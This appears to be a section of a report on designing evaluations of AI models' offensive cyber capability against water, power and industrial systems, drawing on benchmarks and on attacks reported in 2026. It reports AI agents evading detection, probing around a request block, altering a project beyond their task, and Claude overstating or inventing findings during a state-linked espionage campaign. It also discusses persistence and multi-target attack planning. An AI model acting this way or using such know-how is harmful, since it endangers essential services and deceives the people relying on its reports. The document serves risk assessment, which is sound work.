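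The same result covers much less of an attack on the five water utilities. It would show that the model could take over an office network, but every run ended with a password, so the model never had to find a pump controller or predict what would happen if a pump stopped. AISI uses a separate range, Cooling Tower, for industrial systems.

Zero Energy doesn't test whether a model can maintain access for a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a day, whereas the attackers in Ukraine were inside for more than six months. Irregular's CyScenarioBench does test longer operations, and Astra did well on it.

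AISI also had the model attack the same network design in each of the 12 successful runs. The runs therefore show that it can reliably repeat a success against that design, but not how often it would succeed against a company with different equipment and different mistakes in its set-up.

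## Testing knowledge of industrial control systems

A model that has taken over a water utility's office network, as GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company, must still do three things to disrupt the water supply. It must reach the control network and use the protocols there, which are the message formats in which controllers accept commands and report readings. It must also identify which change would harm the physical process.

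Someone can be good at network intrusion, industrial protocols or process engineering and know little about the other two. A network specialist might reach a pump controller but not know how to communicate with it. Someone with the protocol manual could write a new number into the controller's memory without knowing whether it sets the pump's speed, a warning light or nothing at all. A water engineer would know what to change but might never get past the firewall. If a test gives one score for the whole attack, an assessor can't tell which of these skills the model has.

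### Cooling Tower

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's cyber range for industrial systems. The model got stuck on the range's IT sections, so the failure is very little evidence either way about its skill at attacking operational technology. The institute itself cautioned that the result didn't necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks.

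A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The newer version may only have been better at getting through office networks, rather than more knowledgeable about industrial control, since it also finished The Last Ones, a range with no OT, more often.

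The completion rate for the whole range doesn't show how well a model handles the industrial part. That rate is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the model gets through the IT sections and *b* is the chance that it then finishes the industrial part. In April, *a* was apparently close to zero, so the model would have failed whatever *b* was. In May, the product was about 0.3, which fits equally well with a model that always gets through the IT sections and then finishes three times in ten, or one that gets through the IT sections three times in ten and then always finishes.

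Those two models would pose very different risks to a utility whose office network is easy to enter. The second description may be right, but it is based on three runs, and a model that truly succeeds on the industrial part 40% of the time would succeed in all three about 6% of the time.

In that post, AISI published the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones, but only the number of completions for Cooling Tower. The three completions show that the model can sometimes do everything Cooling Tower requires, in a small network without defenders where it already has access. Testers could start some runs inside the control network to find out how often the model can do the industrial part. Those runs would measure *b* directly, and the ordinary runs would still show whether the model can reach the control network by itself.

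### Using the protocols

Some tests cover single stages. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on the systems of a digital substation, a part of the power grid where relays and circuit breakers exchange messages over a network. Of its 81 tasks, 30 involve reading configuration files, 30 involve analysing recorded network traffic, and 21 involve acting on a simulated device over a live connection.

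Models attempted the tasks with ordinary command-line tools and again with a toolkit that provides the substation protocols as ready-made functions. With the toolkit, a model that can't construct a valid message can call a function to do it.

| Model | Files | Recorded traffic | Live device | Live device, with toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 85% | 60% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 | 81% | 90% | 26% | 82% |
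| MiniMax M2.5 | 86% | 75% | 31% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 77% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 23% | 40% | 57% |

Most of the models were good at reading about a substation but much worse at operating one. Keppler and colleagues found that the models knew the standard's terminology but often made mistakes such as trying to change variables that only report a device's status. The toolkit removed most of this difficulty for the better models, so their low scores on the live device without it mainly reflected trouble with protocols. The team has released its code, so an attacker could use the toolkit too, and the higher scores with it are probably the better guide to risk. Newer models, such as those that beat Zero Energy, would probably do even better.

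But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model understands the grid. In a typical live task, the testers tell the model which circuit breaker to switch, then check whether the device's internal state has changed. The breaker isn't connected to a power network, so the model never has to work out whether opening it would black out a town or whether the electricity would take another route.

### From a controller to a physical process

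PLCBench goes further, because its real controllers run simulated tanks and heaters whose levels and temperatures respond to what the model does. Agents held a harmful condition for long enough to count as a success in 75 of 240 runs. GPT 5.5 was much more capable than the other four models. It succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, compared with 15 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and between five and nine each for Kimi K2.7, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

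The controllers also differed. Each faced 60 runs, 12 of them by GPT 5.5.

| Maker of the controller | Runs that found its network service | Runs that got a valid reading | Successes by GPT 5.5, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Schneider | 59 | 58 | 11 |
| Beckhoff | 60 | 12 | 9 |
| Mitsubishi | 12 | 12 | 6 |

On the Beckhoff controller, most agents found the right service but couldn't set up a connection that returned any data. On the Mitsubishi controller, most never found the service at all. Zhou and colleagues had only one controller of each make, so they can't tell whether the protocol or something else about the controller caused these failures.

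The stage scores show that GPT 5.5's main difficulty was communicating with unfamiliar equipment, while the four weaker models also had trouble with the physical process. GPT 5.5 changed a value that the process depended on in 40 runs and went on to sustain the harmful condition in 38 of them. Eight of its ten failures came before it had changed such a value. The other four models changed such a value in 97 runs but succeeded in only 37 of them.

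Zhou and colleagues then put all four processes behind a single common protocol, using a software-only controller. All 60 runs changed a value that mattered to the process, but only half sustained the harmful condition. In a separate comparison on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, success after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64% when the agents could see more of the plant's readings. Part of what looks like missing expertise in a test may therefore be missing information, so an assessor has to decide how much the attacker in the scenario could see.

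PLCBench does not test everything a saboteur has to know. The testers tell the agent which condition to cause, such as a tank more than 85% full, so it has to work out how to cause the condition but not whether doing so would be harmful. The rules also forbid reprogramming the controller or switching it off. Attackers used the switch-off method at the smaller Polish heat plant, where CERT Polska reports that a steam turbine shut down. A model that failed every PLCBench run might still be able to carry out an attack that simple.

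### Three attacks reported in spring 2026

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the Russian security company's industrial team, covers three attacks that help in judging how much each ability matters in practice. Only one took place that quarter.

In May, refrigeration engineers went to an Israeli food plant because its cold rooms were getting warmer. They expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the login on the central one to lock them out, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. The security company Profero blames Cyber Isnaad Front, a persona it believes the Iranian state directs.

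The plant had two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attacker changed only set points, safety limits and alarm settings, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the attacker also wiped the controller's configuration and forced several valves to stay open. Refrigerant escaped into the air, and the attack destroyed three compressors. To rebuild the configuration, the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel. They also had to redesign much of the system around replacement compressors that didn't match the old ones, which took most of a week, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT.

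The attacker used only ordinary settings that a refrigeration engineer might choose, and ran no malware on the controllers. But only one company was affected, and it lost three compressors and some days of work, which is far below any developer's definition of severe harm.

ZionSiphon is malware that seems designed to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace described it in April 2026, but The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026) dates the first known sample to June 2025. Darktrace thought a working version could raise chlorine levels and water pressure. The existing version can't, because a mistake in its check for Israeli network addresses makes it delete itself.

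Dragos' *ZionSiphon* argues that correcting this mistake wouldn't make the malware dangerous. The program names and file locations the malware looks for don't exist, and Dragos thinks a language model probably guessed them. To make it work, its developers would need months of research into desalination and the victim, and probably an intrusion into the victim's network to collect the details. *ZionSiphon* by Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, also reports invented file locations and behaviour that doesn't fit real water treatment.

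DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* gives a more favorable assessment, citing a coherent design, the names of real Israeli plants and a large vocabulary of desalination terms. These assessments are compatible, because it is much harder to learn where a particular plant stores its chlorine settings than to look up plant names and desalination terms.

The remaining case is the failed attempt on the Monterrey water utility's control systems, which was part of a much larger campaign that the company Gambit Security uncovered. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports that a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The group stole 195 million identities and tax records, among many other things. Unit 42, the research team of the security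 company Palo Alto Networks, links the case to attacks that continued into June.

The server Claude picked out at the utility ran an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the plant's control systems and the office network. Dragos reports that Claude recognised the gateway within hours of the attacker gaining access to the IT network, and studied the maker's documentation before guessing passwords. None of the guesses worked, so the case provides no evidence about whether the model could have used the controllers' protocols or harmed the water supply.

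### Is process knowledge the scarce ingredient?

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* uses these cases to argue that few attackers understand an industrial process well enough to cause physical damage. On this view, sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but very few attackers know which valve positions will wreck a compressor.

Several other incidents fit this pattern. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes breaches at water facilities in five Polish towns during 2025. In some of them, the attackers could change how the equipment ran, which put the water supply at risk, but Kaspersky reports no loss of supply. In the United States, hackers altered the fuel readings on storage tanks at gas stations without causing physical damage. Some of these intruders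 may not have wanted to do more than they did.

The contrast between the food plant and ZionSiphon is weaker evidence than it looks, because ZionSiphon's developers made mistakes throughout the malware. Besides the faulty address check, Dragos found errors in the code for infecting USB drives and in the self-destruct routine. Neither involves water treatment, so a desalination engineer's advice would not have made the malware work.

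The Monterrey attack doesn't fit the argument well either. Claude recognised the gateway, but recognising a piece of industrial software is quite different from knowing what happens to a town's water pressure when a particular valve closes. The attack stopped at a password, before the attackers needed that second kind of knowledge. Help Net Security nonetheless treats the recognition as a sign that models can now supply the missing knowledge. Dragos concludes that current models make OT easier for intruders to notice but don't give them new ways to attack it.

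PLCBench is the most direct test, and its results for the best model, GPT 5.5, count against the claim. GPT 5.5 nearly always succeeded once it had found a value that mattered. Zhou and colleagues infer that although attackers once had to learn about a particular plant in advance, a capable agent can increasingly do so during the attack. But GPT 5.5 had a description of the process and live readings. It could also experiment for up to an hour with nobody watching, whereas trial and error in a real plant would set off alarms.

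Who lacks the knowledge also matters. Many engineers understand industrial refrigeration, but few of them break into food plants. A lack of process knowledge is most likely to limit small groups that want a particular, lasting effect, like the criminals in the water example. For attackers who only want to shut a plant down, getting in may be harder than learning the process.

Kaspersky ICS CERT expects that AI tools will soon close the gap between today's ordinary attackers and the specialists of the past. That may well happen, but these cases don't show it yet. Of the three targets, only the food plant suffered physical damage, and neither Kaspersky nor Cooling Post mentions any use of AI there.

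### Questions, simulations and real equipment

Some benchmarks test only a model's knowledge. *CyberCertBench* (2026), for example, covers the knowledge required for cybersecurity certifications. But ZionSiphon shows that correct vocabulary can be of little use, and the models in CritBench couldn't operate some equipment despite their knowledge of its terminology. The questions about a fictional plant in the water example would be more useful, because they test whether a model can choose what harm to cause. In CritBench and PLCBench, the testers make that choice. But engineers would have to mark the answers, which is slower and more expensive than marking multiple choice.

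Simulated plants make it possible to grade a model's work automatically. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in which a model writes control programs for machines that move and handle materials. The simulation feeds sensor readings back to the program as it runs, and the benchmark reports separately whether the program completed its task and whether it broke a safety condition. These are legitimate engineering tasks, so developers can discuss the results more freely than those of an attack test.

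Kim and colleagues also measure how often a program passes a basic check of its format and connections but then fails or behaves unsafely when it runs. Someone designing an attack test could similarly measure how often a model's plan for stopping a pump looks convincing on paper but fails when tried. That rate would show how far to trust a test that uses only questions.

Testing on real controllers reveals obstacles that a simulation can miss. If Zhou and colleagues had used only their software controller, they would have concluded that every model could get as far as changing the process, but fewer than six in ten runs on real controllers did so. Testing on real controllers also takes time. The 240 runs took 118 hours on the controllers, and the team had to restore each controller and check its settings before the next run.

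The testers also ran two checks that their tests were fair, and other testers could copy both. They first let each plant run for an hour without an agent to make sure it didn't drift into the harmful condition by itself. They then used a script that they never showed to the agents to confirm that the condition was achievable. Without the second check, a fault in the equipment could be mistaken for a failure by the model.

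Connecting real controllers to a simulated plant, as in the water example, is a sensible compromise if utilities use the same makes of controller. Testers would still need engineers to judge when the simulated conditions would break a real pump.

### Physical harm as the score

To measure physical harm, testers need a record of the process that the model can't alter and a rule for how long the harm must last. Zhou and colleagues recorded the state of the plant ten times a second and ignored anything the agent claimed to have done. They counted a run as a success if the harmful condition lasted 30 seconds. The agent met this goal in 31% of runs, and in 48% (115 runs) it held a milder warning condition for five seconds. A small change in what counts as harm can therefore change the score a lot.

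The three-day outage in the water example would take three days to test on real controllers, because they run in real time. Testers could use real controllers for the short steps and a faster, fully simulated plant to check whether the effect would last.

Test designers also have to decide how good the plant's automatic protection is. In one PLCBench process, the protection started lowering the water when the tank was 90% full, but the agents only had to keep it above 85%. They succeeded in 25 of the 34 runs in which they had changed a relevant value. If the protection had started at 84%, the same agents might have done much worse. Engineers who know such plants should therefore choose these limits before anyone sees how the models perform.

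A safety system can keep people safe and still interrupt an essential service, so testers shouldn't assume that it has prevented an attack's harm whenever it acts. In April 2026, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT, a student in Taiwan sent a false alarm over the high-speed railway's radio network. Everyone was safe, but the alarm triggered emergency braking that stopped four trains for 48 minutes. If a model could repeatedly force a plant into its safe state, that might be enough for a campaign against essential services.

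### Staff who respond

Neither PLCBench nor AISI's early ranges included people defending the system, yet staff often determine how much harm an attack does. When ransomware hit the control system of a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026, operators ran the plant manually for about 16 hours until they had a replacement server. The city says the plant ran safely throughout. At the Israeli food plant, engineers saved the older refrigeration system in one night but arrived too late to save the newer system's compressors.

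The difference depends partly on how fast the process moves. A full water tower gives staff hours to notice a stopped pump, while a compressor can fail before anyone works out how to respond. Ideally, experienced operators would monitor the simulated plant's displays during the test without knowing when the attack would come. The test should let the model falsify those displays, as the gas station hackers did, because people who see normal readings respond later.

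Experienced operators are expensive and make test runs hard to repeat. Testers could instead replace them with a simple program that restores the correct settings after a fixed delay, and run the test with delays of ten minutes, an hour and a day. An assessor could compare the results with how quickly staff at real utilities react. If a model causes an outage only when nobody intervenes for a day, it's a much smaller threat to a plant with engineers on site than to an unstaffed pumping station.

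### What to publish

A detailed report of a successful test could serve as instructions for an attack. Zhou and colleagues plan to release their scoring rules, process models and the outcome of every run, but they are holding back working attack scripts and the exact sequences of commands that succeeded. Dragos likewise left technical details out of its analysis of ZionSiphon, because it didn't want to help anyone repair the malware.

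If a test is kept secret, assessors can't reproduce its results to check them. But publishing everything would spoil the test, since the answers might end up in later models' training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. It is probably best to publish the scores for every stage, the scoring rules and the help the model received, but to keep at least one plant private. An independent body such as AISI could then run a developer's model on the private plant and report whether its scores there are similar to the published ones.

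## Testing persistence over a long operation

PLCBench gives its agents an hour at most, and GPT-6.2 Astra usually took over AISI's simulated company in less than a day. An attacker who wants to cut off five water utilities in a chosen week may have to stay inside their networks for months. Staying that long takes three abilities that people often call by one name, persistence, and a model can have one without the others.

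In a long operation, the attacker has to keep track of a goal over many steps and recover from mistakes. They also have to keep access when someone restarts a machine, changes a password or replaces a firewall, and stay unnoticed, because staff who find an intruder will try to remove them. A model that can work toward a goal for 20 hours might still set off an alarm in the first ten minutes, and one that is very good at avoiding detection might permanently lose access when its only stolen password is routinely changed.

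### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports signs that the group kept access to some victims' IT networks for at least five years. Most of the victims were in communications, energy, transport and water.

The agencies are highly confident that the group was preparing to disrupt industrial equipment, because its choice of victims and its behaviour don't fit ordinary spying. If they are right, this was an infrastructure-scale campaign, even though the advisory describes no disruption. In one case, the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

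Volt Typhoon mostly logs in with real accounts and uses administrative tools already on the machines, so security software has little malware to find. Someone who knows the administrators' passwords can get back in after defenders rebuild an infected computer, but not after they change the passwords, so the group keeps stealing new ones. At one organisation, it probably copied the database of accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. At another, it did so twice in nine months. Between thefts the group did very little, and it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

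Some campaigns need years, but others need only days or months. The attackers at the smaller Polish heat plant struck 11 days after their first scans, while those in Ukraine waited more than six months. An assessor should base the length of the stay on the scenario. But attackers who are preparing for a future war or crisis don't know when it will come, so they have to stay ready until it does.

### Time horizons

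Most of the published evidence is about finishing long tasks, and it is often expressed as a time horizon. AISI estimates how long a security expert would need for each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which normally falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%.

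In its simplest form, a curve of this kind is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ). Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, *h* is the task length at which *p* is 50%, and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and *h* is eight hours, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then eight hours and its 80% horizon is two, so an assessor should check which one a developer is quoting.

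In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year at the older rate and about 5.9 at the newer one. No single model explains the change, since leaving out any one gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering results by METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 in a study that tested tasks with ten professional security experts.

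Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May 2026, AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its test set also had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. With so few failures, AISI couldn't tell how long a task would have to be before the models' success rates started to fall.

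### How much computing a test allows

AISI based these estimates on runs that capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long a model can work. A fixed cap makes models easier to compare, but it cuts off the longest tasks first.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports joint work with Irregular in which recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. Even at the 50 million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

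The token budget also changes the time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best 80% time horizon from about two hours to about 14. Fourteen hours is longer than the longest task AISI described in May, so the estimate may rest partly on extrapolation. Across models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third.

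A model needs more tokens for tasks that would take an expert longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a model fails a long task under a low cap, an assessor may conclude that it could not persist when it had only run out of tokens. AISI recommends plotting the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

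Extra computing may help a model less with staying unnoticed than with getting exploits to work. AISI suspects that the gains are largest where a model can check its own work and smaller where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. A model can run an exploit and see whether it works, but an intruder may not learn that staff have noticed them until they lose the connection, and extra computing doesn't supply that information.

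### Why a 20-hour task is not a 20-week stay

A time horizon measures how long a task would take human experts, which is different from how long an attacker spends in a network. The Last Ones would take people about 20 hours, and no defender repairs anything while the model works through it.

If an intruder stays in a network for 20 weeks and logs in for one hour a week to check that everything still works, the intruder does only 20 hours of work over 3,360 hours. But between visits, passwords expire, staff replace machines, and someone may read through old logs. The intruder has to work out what has changed since the last visit, fix whatever broke without being noticed, and then leave the network alone for another week.

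Extending the trend line doesn't solve this problem. Going from a 14-hour horizon to 3,360 hours takes about eight doublings, or roughly three years at 4.7 months each. A model with that horizon could do more than a year and a half of full-time expert work, far more than staying undetected requires, but it might still be unable to keep a stolen account working.

The term "time horizon" can mislead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses it for how long an attacker pursues a goal, including preparation. As a rough measure for cyber attacks, it uses dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them. Volt Typhoon went undetected for years in some victims' networks. A model's 14-hour time horizon is on a different scale and shouldn't be compared with dwell time.

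### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack from start to finish, including planning, adapting and recovering when a step fails. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If the average gives equal weight to each of those ten scenarios, Astra succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at the nine.

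This is good evidence that models are getting better at finishing long tasks, and a long campaign depends partly on recovering from failed steps. But Irregular doesn't report how long the scenarios last, or whether anyone in them repairs machines or hunts for the intruder. Astra's score on Irregular's separate evasion tasks stayed flat, so a model that finishes more attacks hasn't necessarily become better at avoiding detection.

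### Tests with active defenders

AISI recognised early that its tests lacked defenders. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that capture-the-flag tasks represent defensive monitoring poorly and discussed building ranges with defensive tools. In May 2026, AISI still called its ranges undefended and said it would add active defences. Zero Energy later had security software but no security team.

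*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either another copy of it or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. Defenders could change passwords, block connections and isolate machines during the attack. On two of the networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network.

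The table shows the main results. In the first two rows, one defender controlled every machine, and each run lasted an hour.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| A technology company | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 6 machines in about 12 hours | 11 machines in under 5 hours |
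| A healthcare provider and a government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions | 0 machines in about 7 hours | 0 machines in under 5 hours |

The zeros in the first two rows mostly reflect the attacker's failure to get in. The defenders blocked nearly all connections within minutes, before the attacker had a foothold, and on the 30-machine network this made every server unreachable. The scoring only counts flags, so a defender wasn't penalized for cutting off the people who use the servers. A water utility couldn't do that to its control network for long. When a defender guarded only one machine, the attacker usually went around it and took 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the larger one.

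The technology company comes closest to testing whether an attacker can keep access. The Opus defender changed every password in the company's central account system but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the defender's password-change commands in the logs and read an administrator's new password from them. Volt Typhoon had to solve a similar problem each time its stolen passwords expired. However, the defender seems to have changed the passwords as a precaution, so the attacker was looking for new passwords rather than regaining lost access.

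These comparisons rest on very few runs. In one of its two attempts on the undefended company, the attacker also took only six machines, because some workstations crashed, so the drop from 11 machines to six could be chance. On the healthcare and government network, the Opus defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and had contained it by minute 48. But the attacker's first undefended session there, which lasted about four hours, reached only three machines, so it is fairer to compare the defended run's zero machines with three than with 16.

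A defender can also detect an intruder quickly and still fail to remove it. At the technology company, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. But alias2-mini then failed to change the passwords that mattered and eventually locked itself out of its own computer, and the attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender. A test should record both when the defenders notice the model and when they remove it.

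### Penalties for being noisy

Testers can also penalize a model for careless actions without a live opponent. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) contains 14 tasks on flawed web applications, based on mistakes that AI agents made in real security work. Each task has a quiet solution and a reckless one. For example, an agent can keep a stolen password to itself or paste it into an upload that the target records in its logs. Three language models read the transcript of each run and decide by majority vote whether the agent revealed itself.

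Dawson and Wood scored 771 runs by eight models. The agents solved the task in 68% of runs, but only 44% of runs were both successful and quiet. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded quietly in 54% of its runs. On one task, agents succeeded 70% of the time but never quietly, because they all received data from the target through a server that investigators could trace or that stayed online afterwards.

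GPT-5.6 Sol responded to a block on repeated requests by looking for ways around it while it was still active. This is risky for an intruder, because the block may mean that someone has noticed the intrusion.

The scores probably understate what an attacker could get from these models, because the instructions didn't tell the agents to be stealthy. They may also overstate how often a real company would notice the agents' actions, because the judges saw every action, whereas a small utility may never look at its logs. Some of the faults, such as deleting data to prove that access works, are mainly failures of professional conduct that an attacker might not care about. No humans checked the judges' verdicts, although the three pairs of judges agreed on 89.9% to 93.9% of runs.

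The next table sorts the tests by what they cover.

| Test | Finishing a long task | Keeping access after repairs | Staying unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's time-horizon tasks | Up to 12 hours of expert work | No | No |
| The Last Ones | About 20 hours of expert work | No | No |
| Zero Energy | Yes | No | Only by automatic security software |
| CyScenarioBench | Yes, including recovery from failed steps | Not reported | Not reported |
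| Irregular's evasion tasks | No | No | Yes, in short tasks |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | Yes, for up to about 12 hours against a defender | Partly | Partly, against an AI defender |
| StealthBench | No | No | Yes, judged from transcripts |

Very few assessments test whether a model can keep its access to a network over a long operation. Lists of attack stages often include a step for keeping access, such as the "foothold" stage in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), in which the attacker establishes a stable presence. But a model can set up a way back into a network within minutes, and testers only learn whether it lasts if the network changes afterwards.

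### Fitting months into a feasible test

Skipping most of the quiet time in a 20-week operation is more practical than running a range for the full 20 weeks with staff working in it, because the developer might well release a newer model before the longer test ended. To shorten the test, assessors would first list events that could make an intruder lose access in 20 weeks, such as a password change, a security update, a replaced laptop or a technician looking into an odd login. They would then run these events one after another, moving the network's clocks forward between them and filling the logs with ordinary staff activity for the missing weeks. The whole test might take two or three days.

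The test should also require the model to resume work after an interruption. After each event, testers could end the session and open a new one in which the model has only its own notes, much like an attacker who comes back a month later. They could also start the test partway through the operation, with a foothold in which two of three stolen passwords have stopped working. Testers could then repeat the difficult part many times without rerunning the original break-in.

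The pass mark for the water example can stay at access to at least four of the five utilities at the end of the run. Testers shouldn't stop a run as soon as the defenders notice something, because a persistent attacker may lose one account and return with another. Testers should record how long the model was locked out and how many alerts it caused while regaining access.

Compressing a long operation into a short test distorts its timing. Twenty weekly visits squeezed into two days look like a burst of logins, unless testers also adjust the times that defenders see. Staff who know they are in a three-day exercise will also be more alert than they would be over months of ordinary work. A short test also leaves out setbacks that might occur during a longer operation, such as investigators at another victim publishing the attackers' methods or police taking down the servers they work from.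 The US government disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic, and a test could include a similar loss.

A compressed test also leaves out the weeks when the best course is to wait, which may be hard for a model. In one StealthBench run, GPT-5.6 Sol found the flag by a harmless route, then kept testing and altered an existing project. Testers could leave a model connected for several idle days, tell it to wait, and count the actions it takes.

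Small risks of losing access are the hardest to measure, because they add up over a long operation. If a model keeps its access through a simulated week in all 12 of its runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 78%, as with the 12 successes on Zero Energy. If the risk were the same every week, a model with that rate would have less than a 1% chance of keeping access for 20 weeks. To be fairly sure that a model has at least an even chance of lasting 20 weeks, testers would need about 87 week-long runs in which it never lost access.

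The attacker could cost little to run. Twenty checks of an hour each would use perhaps tens of millions of tokens, and AISI's most expensive run with a 50-million-token limit cost less than $60. Most of the cost of a realistic test would be defenders' time, so testers could use AI defenders for most of the short runs and human staff for a few. Two or three month-long runs in real time would then show whether models lose access for the same reasons as in the compressed version.

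## Testing coordination across many targets

Coordinating attacks on many targets involves repeating an intrusion many times, choosing targets whose failures make one another worse, and timing the effects to coincide. To attack five water utilities together, for example, an attacker who can stay inside one for months still has to do the same at the other four, and then act on all five in the same week. A model may be very good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

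### Repetition, target choice and timing

A language model is software, so anyone who can run one copy can pay to run a hundred, each as skilled as the first. AISI's testing is a small example. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026. The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours, too long to run one after another in four days, so several copies must have been working at once. A criminal gang that wanted to do twelve times as much by hand would have to find and train more people, any of whom might talk to the police.

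Having extra copies does not solve the problem of choosing targets. For example, two neighbouring towns might be able to send water to each other through a connecting pipe. If one utility fails, the other covers most of the shortage, but if both fail at once, the harm is far greater than the sum of two separate failures. To exploit this, an attacker has to discover the pipe and understand what it does.

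Attackers also have to plan the timing, because they get into some networks earlier than others and must wait until they are ready in all of them. Breaking into extra networks can help a little. If each foothold independently has an 80% chance of surviving until the chosen week, an attacker with five footholds keeps all five only 33% of the time, while an attacker with eight keeps at least five 94% of the time. But the spares are useful only if any five utilities will do, so a foothold in a third town doesn't help when the harm depends on the two towns with the pipe.

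If a model is good at single intrusions, an attacker can use it to repeat them across many targets almost automatically. Choosing the targets and timing the intrusions are separate abilities, so an assessor needs separate evidence for them.

### Campaigns that have already used AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

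Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At that ratio, one person could supervise about two dozen copies of Claude, provided they didn't all need approval at once.

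Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed. Checking is a nuisance with one target but could become the bottleneck with 30, because each copy of Claude makes its own errors. Anthropic called these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although newer models may make them less often.

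The espionage campaign mainly repeated the same kind of work on separate targets. Claude kept a separate record for each one, and the spies did not need to time their thefts together, because stolen secrets are just as useful if they arrive in different weeks. The campaign is good evidence that a model can work on many intrusions at once, but it provides very little evidence about whether a model can choose targets whose failures would make each other worse.

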